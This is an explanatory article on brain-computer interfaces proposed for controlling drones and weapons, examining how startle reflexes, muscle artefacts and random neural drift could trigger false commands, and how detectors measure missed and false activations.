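# Telling deliberate commands from reflexes in brain-computer interfaces for weapons and vehicles

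## How brain-computer interfaces came to be proposed for weapons and vehicles

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and translates it into commands for a device. BCIs are still mainly a medical technology. For example, a person with a spinal injury can move a cursor, wheelchair or robotic arm by attempting to move a hand. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, has been one of the main funders of this work for about two decades, and researchers have connected the same kinds of interface to simulated fighter aircraft and small drones.

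Mistakes have more serious consequences when a BCI controls an armed vehicle instead of a wheelchair. A user can correct an accidental cursor movement but not an accidental shot. A BCI for a weapon therefore has to respond only to commands its operator means to give and ignore everything else the electrodes pick up, including reflexes, startle, stray thoughts and electrical noise.

### What the electrodes record

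Neurons signal with small electric currents, and electrodes measure the resulting voltages. Electroencephalography (EEG) does this from the scalp. It needs no surgery, but the skull weakens and smears the signal, so each electrode records the summed activity of a vast number of neurons, at some millionths of a volt. A blink or a clenched jaw produces a bigger voltage at the same electrode. Electrocorticography places the electrodes under the skull, on the brain's surface, and records the timing of brain activity more accurately. According to *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer by Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) for the UN's disarmament research institute, electrodes that penetrate the cortex are more precise still. These electrodes can pick up the firing of single cells. Some newer implants sit inside a vein in the brain, which avoids open surgery.

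Implants give a better signal, but few healthy soldiers would want to accept their drawbacks. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that implants were only beginning to move from short laboratory sessions to long-term use at home, and that the patient groups were too small and the follow-up too patchy to call any type generally safe. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), reports that many implants also fail after the first year because signals degrade or batteries and mechanical parts give out. Most proposals for able-bodied operators therefore start from EEG, the noisiest of these methods.

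### From voltage to command

A person might turn a vehicle to the right by imagining a movement of the right hand. An amplifier samples the voltage at each electrode hundreds of times a second. Software filters out mains hum and slow drift, cuts the signal into short overlapping windows, and reduces each window to a few numbers called features. For imagined hand movement, the usual feature is the strength of rhythms between roughly 8 and 30 cycles a second over the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. These rhythms weaken on the side opposite the imagined hand.

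The features go to the decoder, the algorithm that maps recorded brain activity to a command or to no command. In its simplest form a decoder is a weighted sum,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are the features and s is the score for "turn right". The weights w and the offset b come from calibration, a session in which the user imagines the movement over and over on cue, so that the software has labelled examples to fit. If s is high enough, the vehicle turns.

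Two properties of this arithmetic are important for weapons. The decoder computes a score for every window, including those in the no-control state, when the user is not trying to give a command. It also computes a score for any input, even a pattern that never occurred during calibration, and the formula does not guarantee that this score will be low.

### Active and reactive interfaces

An active BCI responds to a deliberate mental act, such as attempting a hand movement. In the best-known vehicle example, students at the University of Minnesota (2013) wore an EEG cap to steer a small flying robot around a gym, turning it, raising it and sending it through a ring by imagining hand movements. A gun turret that fired when the gunner imagined clenching both fists would work on the same principle.

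A reactive BCI uses the brain's response to an outside stimulus. In 2023 researchers at the University of Technology Sydney had people direct a four-legged robot by looking at flickering squares on a display. Each square flickers at its own rate, and activity in the visual cortex follows the rate of whichever square the person attends to, so the decoder can identify the square by detecting that rate. For weapons, the usual proposal is target recognition. A screen flashes aerial images at an analyst while software looks for an evoked potential, a voltage change that follows a stimulus after a roughly fixed delay. One such change tends to appear about a third of a second after a person spots what they were looking for, and the system marks the image that produced it as a target.

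Reactive and active BCIs go wrong in different ways. An analyst recognises a tank involuntarily, and recognising it is not the same as deciding to destroy it, so a reactive weapon that fired directly on the evoked potential would have skipped the decision. An active BCI at least starts from something the user does on purpose. Alona Barnea, who heads neurotechnology research at Israel's defence ministry, explained the appeal of the motor cortex to Ynetnews' *Flying drones with your eyes* by noting that "even thinking about moving the hand activates those same neurons." That overlap lets a motionless person steer a drone, but it also means that a thought about a movement, or a movement made for some other reason, can produce a signal much like a command.

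### A shell lands near the operator

Suppose an operator in a trench is steering an armed ground vehicle through an EEG cap worn under the helmet. Imagining moving the right or left hand turns the vehicle, and imagining clenching both fists fires its gun. A shell lands thirty metres away. The startle reflex, a fast involuntary defensive reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, shuts the operator's eyes, hunches the shoulders and perhaps clenches the hands. Muscles in the scalp, jaw and neck produce large voltages at the electrodes. The bang also evokes a response in the brain, and any hand movement that follows involves the motor cortex. The decoder converts all these signals into a score for each command several times a second. If the score for "fire" is highest, the gun fires. This is a false activation, a command the system issues when the user gave none.

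Blocking all output for a second or two after any loud noise could keep reflexes from triggering commands, but it would also cause missed commands, which are deliberate commands that the system fails to detect. The operator may most want to reverse the vehicle or shoot back during those seconds. Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other, and both are dangerous on a battlefield.

A flinching hand can also jerk a joystick, and soldiers have fired rifles by accident for as long as they have had them. Gunsmiths responded by adding trigger guards, safety catches and springs that take real force to compress. A brain-computer interface has no similar safeguard between a burst of scalp voltage and the decoder's output unless an engineer adds one.

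### From the simulator to the courtyard

According to Barnea, an army might want brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) so that a commander could direct a drone overhead without letting go of a weapon. Mantellassi and Madziwa write more broadly that soldiers work with a growing number of uncrewed machines and data streams and have to make decisions faster, and that some military thinkers now regard the human as the least efficient part of the system. A direct link to the brain is one proposed remedy, and Mantellassi and Madziwa count the control of uncrewed vehicles among the most probable military uses of BCIs.

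The demonstrations that made the idea famous took place in simulators. In 2015 DARPA disclosed that Jan Scheuermann, a woman with paralysis who had electrodes in her motor cortex, had flown a simulated F-35 fighter. Three years later Justin Sanchez, who ran the agency's biological technology office, announced at its sixtieth anniversary event that brain signals could now command "not just one aircraft but three simultaneous types of aircraft" (quoted by the aviation site Fighter Sweep). Some of the press exaggerated this, such as The Sociable (2018), which reported "the telepathic piloting of drones" although the aircraft existed only in software. Axe (2018), in *The U.S. Military Is Working on Mind-Control for Drones*, was more careful and judged full mental control of drones to be "still a long way off". Both tests relied on implants in volunteers with paralysis, who were not under fire.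 They showed that a person can steer a simulated aircraft through a decoder, but did not test what the decoder would do when that person was startled or busy with something else.

Researchers were meanwhile testing nonsurgical BCIs with real aircraft. In 2016 Panagiotis Artemiadis at Arizona State University, with DARPA's support, tested whether one operator in an EEG cap could guide three drones, according to Mobility Engineering's *Drone Control*. In 2018 DARPA launched the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme to narrow the performance gap between scalp devices and implants. The programme named the control of drones among its aims, according to ASIS International's *Thought-Controlled Drones*, and DARPA funded six teams the following year. By 2020 the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, thought BCIs were ready to begin moving from the laboratory into military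 operations. Tim Marler, who co-wrote the RAND study, added in Breaking Defense (2020) that "there is much more work that needs to be completed".

The most recent demonstration to draw attention came in late September 2026 from NeuroDoctrine, a startup developing neural interfaces for defence and space. According to Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026), an article on a technology investment site, an operator flew three small commercial drones over a courtyard in Manchester, hands in pockets, wearing a headband with dry electrodes against the back of the skull. NeuroDoctrine advertises 98% accuracy, a delay under 300 milliseconds and more than 500 machines per operator, but by the article's account it has published no test data for any of these figures.

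The 98% means little without the data. It could be the share of deliberate commands that the decoder classified correctly, which would not show how often the drones received a command when the operator was giving none. For a weapon, that rate is the first thing to check. The electrodes sit over the visual cortex, which would suit a reactive BCI with flickering targets, but the company has not said whether it uses such targets. Its founder, Zied Tayeb, says calibration takes about six hours for each new user.

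One sensible precaution in the design is that the operator only selects a pre-programmed task, which the drone's own autopilot carries out, so the decoder has to tell apart only a few commands. Tayeb also argues that nobody should trust fully autonomous systems with weapons and that a neural link keeps a person in the decision, though lawyers dispute whether a decoded command amounts to meaningful human control. In Manchester Digital's *In the Spotlight with MyelinZ*, an interview named after Tayeb's other company, Tayeb says that NeuroDoctrine is raising a further £20 million and that a defining challenge of the field is getting measures of brain health that stay reliable outside controlled clinical settings. Measuring brain health is a different task from flying drones, but both depend on reading a weak signal in uncontrolled surroundings.

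About five weeks after the flight, RAND's European arm and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They drew on nine interviews with researchers and company staff and on a workshop that worked through seven scenarios. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), they found that no commercially available BCI had demonstrated robust augmentation beyond normal human capability under real-world conditions. The experts they consulted expect the first real gains to come in the control of external devices, but their report gives no date.

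That finding does not contradict the Manchester flight, because it concerns products on sale and its standard is whether they outperform an unaided healthy person. That standard seems right for military use. A person with paralysis gains a great deal from a slow and fallible BCI because they often have no alternative, whereas an able-bodied soldier can already use a joystick.

### Research programmes and fielded systems

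Israel's programme is the most openly ambitious of the current ones. According to an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, Barnea confirmed at a conference in Tel Aviv on 10 February 2026 that the defence ministry was working on "using the brain to communicate with drones". The writer says that bypassing the motor cortex will cut reaction times from seconds to milliseconds, and that Israel has "a decisive lead". Barnea describes a more modest approach, which relies on the motor cortex and uses simple commands, such as left, right and forward, that take training to learn. Barnea calls the work high-risk research in which "we expect many failures".

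It is doubtful in any case that BCIs would make control faster. Activity in the motor cortex precedes a finger movement by about a tenth of a second, so bypassing the hand can save only about that much time. A decoder that takes anywhere near the 300 milliseconds NeuroDoctrine advertises would cancel that saving. The better argument for BCIs is that they leave the operator's hands free.

Much of the other military work does not involve control. Sternstein (2026) reported in *AI-powered military neurotech* that the US Air Force is paying for a $1.2 million study of headphones that track the wearer's cognitive fitness. NATO's technology accelerator has backed a company that decodes brain signals to help train pilots. A headset that misjudges fatigue causes its own problems, but it does not steer a vehicle or fire a weapon.

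The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare* (2025) predicts that brain-machine interfaces will be essential to developing land-based military drones. The Belfer Center's *Augmentation Nation* describes human augmentation as moving rapidly towards "field-ready tools", but it groups BCIs with wearable prosthetics and gene-modulated endurance, so it is a poor guide to brain-controlled weapons. Mantellassi and Madziwa, who look only at neurotechnology, describe its military use as "still in its very early stages", with much of the research confined to laboratories in a few countries.

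No armed force has announced that it has a brain-controlled weapon or vehicle in service. That does not prove that none exists, since Israel kept Barnea's department secret until early 2026. At least one vendor, Cryptolab, advertises a drone-control headband that unnamed defence partners are evaluating, though that is still some way short of deployment. Even people with a motive to point to a fielded system have not done so. The NSCEB staff wrote their paper in September 2026 to warn Washington that China was pulling ahead, and their main evidence was China's approval that March of the first implantable BCI for commercial use. The paper mentions drone swarms under neural control only as something that countries "could" build.

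## What deliberate, reflexive and startled brain activity look like

A gunner who means to fire and a gunner who flinches at a shell burst both produce brain activity that a decoder can score. To recognise the deliberate act, engineers usually look for one of four signals: the readiness potential, a weakening of the motor rhythms, a rise in high-frequency power in the motor cortex, or the P300 response to a significant stimulus. Each can also appear when a person has given no command, for reasons that differ by signal.

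### Signals of a deliberate act

Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential in 1964. They recorded EEG on magnetic tape while people flexed a finger at moments of their own choosing, then played the tape backwards from the instant the muscle became active. The readiness potential appeared as a slow negative voltage that began about a second and a half before that instant. *To jump or not to jump* (Nann, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) puts its peak in those recordings at 10 to 15 millionths of a volt, at the top of the head. The early part comes from areas on both sides of the brain that help prepare movements. A steeper part begins about 400 milliseconds before the movement and comes largely from the area of motor cortex that controls the moving limb. A decoder that must identify which hand is about to move has to rely mostly on this steeper part.

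The readiness potential is so small that other brain activity at the same electrode easily obscures it, so Kornhuber and Deecke averaged recordings from about 250 movements to make it visible. A weapon would have to act on the recording from a single movement. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025), the voltage in single trials becomes more negative before a deliberate button press only about two thirds of the time, and more positive the rest of the time.

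Nann and colleagues recorded the readiness potential in two semi-professional cliff divers before 30 bungee jumps from a 192-metre platform and 32 jumps from a height of one metre. The average wave peaked at roughly 20 millionths of a volt in both situations. Two people are too few to show that fear makes no difference, but the recordings do show that the readiness potential can still occur when someone is really afraid, and that portable equipment can detect it.

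The second signal, event-related desynchronisation, is a weakening of the motor rhythms that a decoder of imagined hand movements relies on. The rhythms commonly fall by some tens of per cent from their resting level. According to *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (2026), they weaken gradually and reach about the same level just before each response, whether the response is fast or slow. This consistency makes the drop attractive as a trigger.

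The brain activity that precedes a deliberate movement depends heavily on whether the person can predict when to act. In *Early and Unintentional Release of Planned Motor Actions during Motor Cortical Preparation* (MacKinnon, Allen and colleagues, 2013), nine men held a small weight and let go of it at a tone. When a warning tone came 3.5 seconds ahead, a slow negative wave much like the readiness potential built up from about 1.5 seconds before the muscles acted, and the faster of the motor rhythms weakened significantly in six of the nine men during the last part of preparation. When the release tone came at a random moment without warning, the wave began only 0.15 seconds before the muscles acted, and the rhythm weakened significantly in only one man. An operator who shoots at a target that suddenly appears has no chance to prepare either, so both signals may be faint when the operator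 most needs the decoder to work.

High-frequency power, from roughly 70 to 150 cycles a second, is the most precise of the four signals. Unlike the slower rhythms, which weaken, it rises around the start of a movement, in a small area of cortex that corresponds closely to the moving body part. Electrodes on or in the brain pick it up well, but an EEG headset barely can, because the signal is very weak at the scalp and muscles produce voltages at the same frequencies. EEG researchers often discard these frequencies altogether. MacKinnon and colleagues, for example, filtered out everything above about 62 cycles a second before they analysed the rhythms.

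Target-recognition systems rely on an evoked potential called the P300. It is a positive wave of several millionths of a volt, largest over the top and back of the head, and it appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus that is rare or important to the person. It looks much the same whether or not the person then decides to act.

### The first half-second of a startle

When a shell lands nearby, the sound passes from the inner ear to a relay in the brainstem and on to a group of giant neurons in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. These neurons send fast signals down the spinal cord to muscles throughout the body, and the circuit does not need the cortex. *What Is the StartReact Effect?* (Carlsen and Maslovat, 2026) explains that the giant neurons fire only when they receive strong input almost all at once, which is why a sudden bang startles people and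 a slowly rising roar generally does not.

Signals from touch and the balance organs add to sound in triggering startle, probably at the same site, according to *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions* (2015). A blast wave that shakes the ground should therefore startle people more readily than its noise alone. A jolt can also startle people without any noise. In an experiment in *Evidence for Startle Effects due to Externally Induced Lower Limb Movements* (2017), a machine abruptly moved people's legs while they were ready to move a wrist. When the leg movement startled them, the wrist responded in about 210 milliseconds instead of 233. Someone steering a drone from the back of a moving truck would routinely feel jolts like that.

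The muscles react in a fairly fixed order. The eyelids close first, 10 to 12 milliseconds after the eyelid muscle becomes active, according to *In the Blink of an Eye* (2012). *Evidence for Increased High Alpha Intermuscular Coherence as a Measure of Reticulospinal Motor Drive* (2026) measured later responses at about 59 milliseconds in the neck muscle, 71 in the shoulder and 76 in the biceps. The neck and trunk bend forward, the elbows flex and the forearms turn inward. *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders* (2022) interprets this posture as a defensive stance.

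By then the cortex has barely begun its main response. Sound also reaches it by a separate route and evokes a negative wave followed by a positive one, both large at the top of the head, over roughly the next two tenths of a second. Even a mild tone does this. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) interrupted people with ordinary beeps and saw a negative deflection begin about 150 milliseconds later, at the electrodes they were using to measure the readiness potential. A rare and alarming bang can also evoke a P300-like wave, and the flinch causes the skin and joints to send signals back to the cortex. A decoder that relies only on a negative voltage at the top of the head, or only on a P300, could classify the brain's response to any shell burst as a command from the operator.

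Scalp electrodes also pick up voltages from the eyes and muscles. The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back, so a blink produces a swing of a hundred millionths of a volt or more at the forehead, many times the size of a readiness potential. Muscle activity ranges from about 20 to several hundred cycles a second, so it can look like a burst of high-frequency power from the brain. In the range of the motor rhythms, it tends to hide a genuine drop in power, which would cause a missed command. If the muscles contract harder on one side, a decoder that compares the two halves of the head might mistake the difference for an imagined hand movement.

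Some of the muscles that respond to a startling sound are close to the electrodes in NeuroDoctrine's headband, which makes the problem worse. Carlsen and Maslovat list the jaw and neck muscles among the earliest and most likely to respond. The jaw muscles spread over the temples, and several neck muscles attach to the back of the skull.

Laboratories limit this contamination partly by keeping volunteers still and discarding affected data. Kornhuber and Deecke's volunteers sat in a shielded cage with their heads against a rest. MacKinnon and colleagues discarded trials that contained blinks or other artefacts, and Gavenas and colleagues dropped about 3% of trials by eye and removed blinks from the rest with software. These methods are reasonable for studying the brain, but they leave published graphs without much of what a startled operator's headset would record. Discarding bad data would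 also be too late if a weapon had already fired in response to it.

Startle responses vary between people and usually fade with repetition. Carlsen and Maslovat report that sounds of 120 decibels or more trigger a measurable neck response on over 80% of trials in healthy young adults, while sounds of 100 to 104 decibels do so on fewer than 20%. A fifth or more of healthy people may show no neck response at all. People also get used to being startled quickly. In *Evidence for Increased High Alpha Intermuscular Coherence*, the neck responded on 56% of trials in the first block and 13% in the fourth. After a day of shelling, a soldier may hardly react to one more round. However, this habituation is much weaker while a person is preparing a movement, according to *StartReact effects in first dorsal interosseous muscle* (2018). An operator about to give a command is in that state.

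### When a bang releases a planned movement

In the 1990s the neurologist Josep Valls-Solé and colleagues asked people to make a simple movement, such as bending a wrist back, as soon as they saw a signal. On a few random trials, a bang of about 130 decibels came with the signal, and the movement began in less than 80 milliseconds. In some people that was shorter than the calculated minimum time for a command to travel through the cortex and down to the muscle. The pattern of muscle activity was normal, but participants said something other than their will seemed to have started the movement. Researchers call this the StartReact effect, and Carlsen and Maslovat define it as a startle setting off a prepared movement early and involuntarily.

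MacKinnon and colleagues tested how ready a person has to be for a loud sound to trigger a prepared movement. They played a sound of about 124 decibels at various moments before the men holding the weights expected the release tone. The men had firm instructions not to let go early. A sound 1.5 seconds before the expected tone made them drop the weight on 20% of trials, and one in the last tenth of a second did so on more than 80%. The larger the slow negative wave over the cortex had grown, the more often they dropped the weight. When the release tone came at random, the timing of the loud sound no longer mattered, but the men differed greatly, from one who rarely let go to another who did so on nearly every trial.

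The startled men also made the correct movement, relaxing the biceps and opening their fingers in the usual sequence. To release a weight without the forearm jerking upwards, a person has to relax the biceps just before opening the fingers, whereas a plain startle tends to bend the elbow.

A startle that triggers an action already prepared is the hardest case for a machine meant to obey only deliberate commands. A gunner who has picked a target and is waiting for permission to fire has the action ready. If a bang triggers it, a decoder that outputs "fire" has identified the plan correctly, but the gunner had not yet chosen to carry it out, and the movement itself would not reveal the mistake.

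Neck muscle activity might help identify involuntary movements. Carlsen and Maslovat describe an experiment in which an irrelevant sound played up to a second before the signal to move, so any movement between the sound and the signal had to be involuntary. Activity in the neck muscle identified these movements better than either the loudness of the sound or the speed of the response. False positives and false negatives came to less than 20% in most conditions. That is good enough for sorting laboratory trials, but a safety device that failed anywhere near that often would need backups.

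A startle may drive the limb largely from below the cortex, so it is less clear what a brain decoder would register at such a moment. In one study that Carlsen and Maslovat review, EEG showed the usual movement-related waves before ordinary wrist movements but not before movements released by a startle. For *The Existence of the StartReact Effect Implies Reticulospinal, Not Corticospinal, Inputs Dominate* (2022), Tapia, Tohyama and colleagues recorded single neurons in two macaques that had learned to move an arm to a target on cue. A loud sound with the cue sped up the movement by 30 to 45 milliseconds. Firing in the motor cortex decreased between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the cue, while firing in the reticular formation briefly increased.

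The cortex probably still contributes to startled movements. A magnetic pulse that briefly silences the motor cortex delays them too, though by less than it delays ordinary movements. Carlsen and Maslovat conclude that signals from the cortex and brainstem combine in the spinal cord.

If they are right, a BCI might be less prone to this error than a finger on a trigger, because the brainstem would move the hand while a decoder reading the cortex would find a weaker movement signal than usual. It would be unwise to rely on this too heavily. Taken together, the neurons that Tapia and colleagues recorded in the motor cortex still distinguished clearly between the planned targets after the loud sound, so a decoder could have extracted the plan. A decoder designed to respond to preparation alone might fire before any loud sound. The participants in all these experiments also made real movements,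 so the results don't show whether a startle can release an imagined fist-clench that an operator is holding ready.

### Readiness without a decision

For decades most researchers took the readiness potential as evidence that the brain had begun preparing a particular movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that much of it is random drift. In their model, activity in the motor system rises and falls by chance, and a movement begins whenever it happens to cross a threshold. The level of activity x changes at each small time step dt by

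dx = (I − kx)dt + cξ√dt,

where I is a constant push towards moving, k is a leak that pulls the level back down, ξ is a fresh random number at each step and c sets the size of the noise.

With the values that Schurger and colleagues fitted (I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1), the push and the leak balance at I/k = 0.22. The threshold is 0.298, so the push alone would never start a movement. But noise makes the activity vary around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1, which puts the threshold only about 0.8 standard deviations above the average. The noise will therefore carry the activity over the threshold before long. In this model, agreeing to press a button at some point in the next few seconds means bringing the activity close to the threshold and waiting for it to cross.

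The slow ramp in the EEG then comes from how researchers average the recordings. They line them up at the moment of movement, which is the moment of crossing. Because the level changes little from one instant to the next, it must usually have been high shortly before each crossing too. Averaging the random paths therefore produces a smooth rise before movement, even if no single path contained a moment when preparation began. Schurger and colleagues chose the model's values to match how long people waited before pressing a button, and with those values the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential.

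They also played clicks at unpredictable times in some trials, while people waited to press the button whenever they felt like it. The click told them to press at once. If activity drifts at random, the quickest responses should come from trials in which it happened to be near the threshold already. As predicted, the EEG before the quickest responses had been drifting in the negative direction since well before the click, although nobody could have known that the click was coming.

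This is troubling for a weapon. If the level constantly drifts up and down, it will often come close to the threshold and fall away again, and a detector set to respond to the early part of the wave would treat some of those rises as commands. Schurger and colleagues apply their model only up to about 150 milliseconds before the movement, and they attribute the activity after that to carrying out the movement. This later activity is a better sign of a real command, but waiting for it leaves little time to intervene if the command is a mistake.

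Other explanations are possible. Gavenas and colleagues note that a signal that rises steadily, with a different slope on each trial, can produce a similar average. They tried to distinguish between these explanations in an experiment with 24 students. Participants sometimes heard a beep, which meant they should hold still and report whether they had been preparing to move. The readiness potential before the beep was no larger when they said yes than when they said no, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by about eleven to one. Earlier studies had found a link between the readiness potential and reported preparation. Gavenas and colleagues could reproduce that link by including trials on which participants had been too far along to stop, which suggests how it arose. The drop in the faster motor rhythms was associated with reported preparation, so it seems a better guide than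 the readiness potential to what a person is aware of planning.

*The performance of mind* (2026) reasonably objects that participants in the older experiments on free will formed the intention to move when they agreed to take part, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. That may be enough to defend the freedom of a finger movement in a laboratory, but when someone fires a weapon, the moment is often part of the decision. A gunner may be fully willing to shoot at a vehicle, but not while a child is walking past it.

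### Motor cortex activity without a command

The motor cortex is next to the area that receives touch, and the two are closely connected. When someone else bends a person's relaxed wrist, the rhythms over both areas weaken and then rebound, much as they do with a voluntary movement. Touching the hand has a similar but smaller effect, as does watching another person grasp something. Part of the effect of watching may come from visual attention, which weakens a rhythm of similar frequency at the back of the head. If a comrade grabs an operator's arm, or the operator watches a drone's gripper close on a screen, the operator's brain may produce some of the pattern that a decoder has learned to treat as a command.

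Timing helps to separate these cases because the rhythms begin to weaken before a voluntary movement but only after a passive one has started. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) also describes the readiness potential as absent or reduced before involuntary and automatic movements. A decoder can use these differences only if it has a start time for the movement, and an operator who only imagines moving doesn't provide one.

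### Attempts to separate them

Classifying single events is much harder than finding a difference between averages. The most impressive single-trial result in Lavazza's review comes from Itzhak Fried and colleagues, who used electrodes inside the brain to record 1,019 neurons while 12 people moved a finger at will. Using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, they could predict a decision to move with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the person reported making it. All the movements were voluntary, so the study did not test how well the method handles flinches.

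*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared self-initiated with instructed actions, which is closer to the distinction between deliberate commands and reflexes. Participants waited for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip ahead when they chose, and in others they skipped only on instruction. The actions were the same and equally frequent, but the EEG became more uniform from trial to trial before the self-initiated skips. This is evidence that choosing when to act has a distinct effect on brain activity. However, the effect is measured across many trials, and the instructed skips were also deliberate.

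Accuracy figures also need care, because a decoder that scores well on recordings cut around known movements can do much worse on a continuous signal in which nobody has marked when the movements occur. Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, simulated a walker who steps left or right at random between two walls, each with a lamp switch that works only at random moments. They cut the record into stretches that each ended with one of the lamps lighting up, and trained a standard classifier on the walker's position. The classifier could tell "left" stretches from "right" ones well before the end, although the walker's position did not predict that a lamp was about to light. Its advantage came entirely from choosing the stretches after the outcome was known.

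No one in the startle experiments above was controlling a device through a BCI when startled. The experiments measured muscle activity or recorded brain activity for later analysis, so they provide no false-activation rate for an operator under fire. In the table, "both" means a signal can accompany a deliberate act and can also appear during or after a startle.

| Signal | Present in | What complicates it |
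|---|---|---|
| Readiness potential | Deliberate action | Random drift can resemble it; it is weak when the person cannot anticipate the moment |
| Drop in motor rhythms (8–30 cycles a second) | Both | It starts before a deliberate movement, but touch and passive movement also cause it |
| High-frequency power in motor cortex | Both | Sensation from a flinch can raise it; at the scalp, muscle activity looks similar |
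| P300 | Both | It follows any rare or important stimulus, whatever the person decides to do |
| Sound-evoked wave at the top of the head | Startle | Harmless sounds evoke it too, including a cue to act |
| Burst of neck and jaw muscle activity | Startle | Some people never show it, and turning the head or clenching the teeth looks similar |
| Blink | Both | People blink all the time |

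## Detecting that a command is being given at all

Most laboratory tests of BCIs set the timing of each command in advance. A cue appears on a screen, the volunteer imagines moving the left or right hand, and the software analyses the next few seconds. Because a command is expected in that window, the software only has to identify which one it is. An operator steering an armed vehicle gives commands at unpredictable moments and spends most of a patrol giving none, so the software must first determine, several times a second, whether the operator is giving a command at all.

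An asynchronous BCI works without cues. According to *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), Mason and Birch introduced the first asynchronous brain-controlled switch and stressed that a practical system must continuously distinguish intended control from the no-control state.

To detect whether a command is being given, engineers can train the decoder to recognise rest as an extra class. Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy-based Motion Intention Identification for Brain-Computer Interface*, point out that rest is hard to model because it includes everything a person might think or feel while not giving a command. A decoder trained on rest and commands can therefore still mistake an untrained mental state for a command. Engineers can also apply rules to the decoder's output, such as thresholds and votes, to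 reduce unwanted commands.

Cues also distort the data that decoders learn from. A symbol that suddenly appears on a screen produces an evoked potential, which is absent when people act in their own time. Crell, Kostoglou and colleagues reduced this effect in *A novel paradigm for fast training data generation in asynchronous movement-based BCIs* (2025) by having people clench a fist whenever a slowly rotating cross lined up with a fixed one. Cued and self-paced movements still produced different signals after movement began. The more a person's signals differed between the two conditions at an electrode over the left motor cortex, the fewer of their self-paced movements the decoder detected (r = −0.80, in nine people).

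Classifiers can perform much worse on a continuous signal than on selected windows. Kueper, Kartik and Kirchner (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Asynchronous EEG-Based Movement Prediction using Classifier Ensembles*, recorded EEG from 14 healthy people who reached for a button whenever they chose. On windows cut from known moments of rest and movement, each of their three classifiers had a median accuracy above 84%. When the same classifiers ran over whole trials, as if to trigger an exoskeleton's movement, they got only 35% to 57.5% of trials right.

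That drop is less surprising given that each trial contained about 65 overlapping windows of rest before the movement was due, and one false detection in any of them made the trial a failure. If each window had a 1% chance of error and the errors were independent, 48% of trials would fail.

### Counting errors by the minute

Evaluating a detector requires both its sensitivity, which is the share of deliberate commands it detects, and its number of false activations per minute. A system needs good figures for both, because it could avoid all false activations by never responding, or detect every command by responding constantly.

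A detector can have high accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, and still have a dangerous false-activation rate. A detector that decides ten times a second makes 600 decisions a minute. If it wrongly classifies 1% of no-control windows as commands, it produces six false activations a minute, or 360 an hour, before any filtering. Accuracy can also be high when a detector misses every command. If a gunner gives a one-second command every ten minutes, only 10 windows in 6,000 contain a command, so a detector that never detected one would be 99.8% accurate.

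Scoring whole trials also hides the rate of false clicks. Chetty, Kacker and colleagues (2025), in *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, tested people with paralysis who had electrodes on a stent in a vein beside the motor cortex. The decoder made a prediction every 100 milliseconds, but the researchers scored each ten-second rest period as a single trial, which was correct if no click occurred. A detector that got 95% of such rest periods right would make at least five false clicks in 1,000 seconds of rest, or 18 an hour.

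The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of detections that are genuine, so it depends on how often commands occur in the test. In *Toward asynchronous EEG-based BCI*, Hernández-Del-Toro, Reyes-García and Villaseñor-Pineda (2021) searched continuous EEG for imagined words such as "up" and "select". Their best F1 scores on three datasets were 0.68 to 0.79 out of 1, but every trial contained a word between two idle periods. In hours of recording with only a few words, the same detector would produce a much larger share of false detections.

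### Inside one click detector

*A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface* (Candrea, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes every step of a click detector. Its user was a 61-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons had placed two 64-electrode grids on the surface of his brain, over areas that control the arm and face. He clicked by attempting a brief grasp with his right hand. He could still partly close his fingers, so the researchers could see on video when each attempt began and count missed commands and false activations.

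Each session began with the participant sitting still for a minute while the software measured the resting power at each electrode. After that, the software received new voltages every 100 milliseconds. Each time, it calculated the power between 110 and 170 Hz over the latest 256 milliseconds and compared it with the resting level, producing one number for each of the 128 electrodes.

Candrea and colleagues left out the slower motor rhythms because they would have blurred the boundary between rest and grasp. These rhythms sometimes weakened before the cue in training, probably in anticipation, and they rebounded after the movement.

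A small neural network used the ten latest sets of numbers, covering about a second, to classify each moment as "rest" or "grasp", whichever it calculated to be more probable. Candrea and colleagues had trained the network on 480 cued grasps, recorded in under 44 minutes, with equal numbers of rest and grasp examples.

The software kept the latest seven classifications as votes and clicked only when enough of them were for "grasp". With a seven-vote threshold, all seven had to be for "grasp", which took at least 0.7 seconds. With a four-vote threshold, any four of the seven were enough, which took at least 0.4 seconds.

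A one-second lock-out followed each click so that one grasp could not produce two clicks. A lock-out limits how quickly false activations can repeat, but it cannot prevent the first. On a weapon, it could also block an urgent stop command given right after another command, if the same detector handled both.

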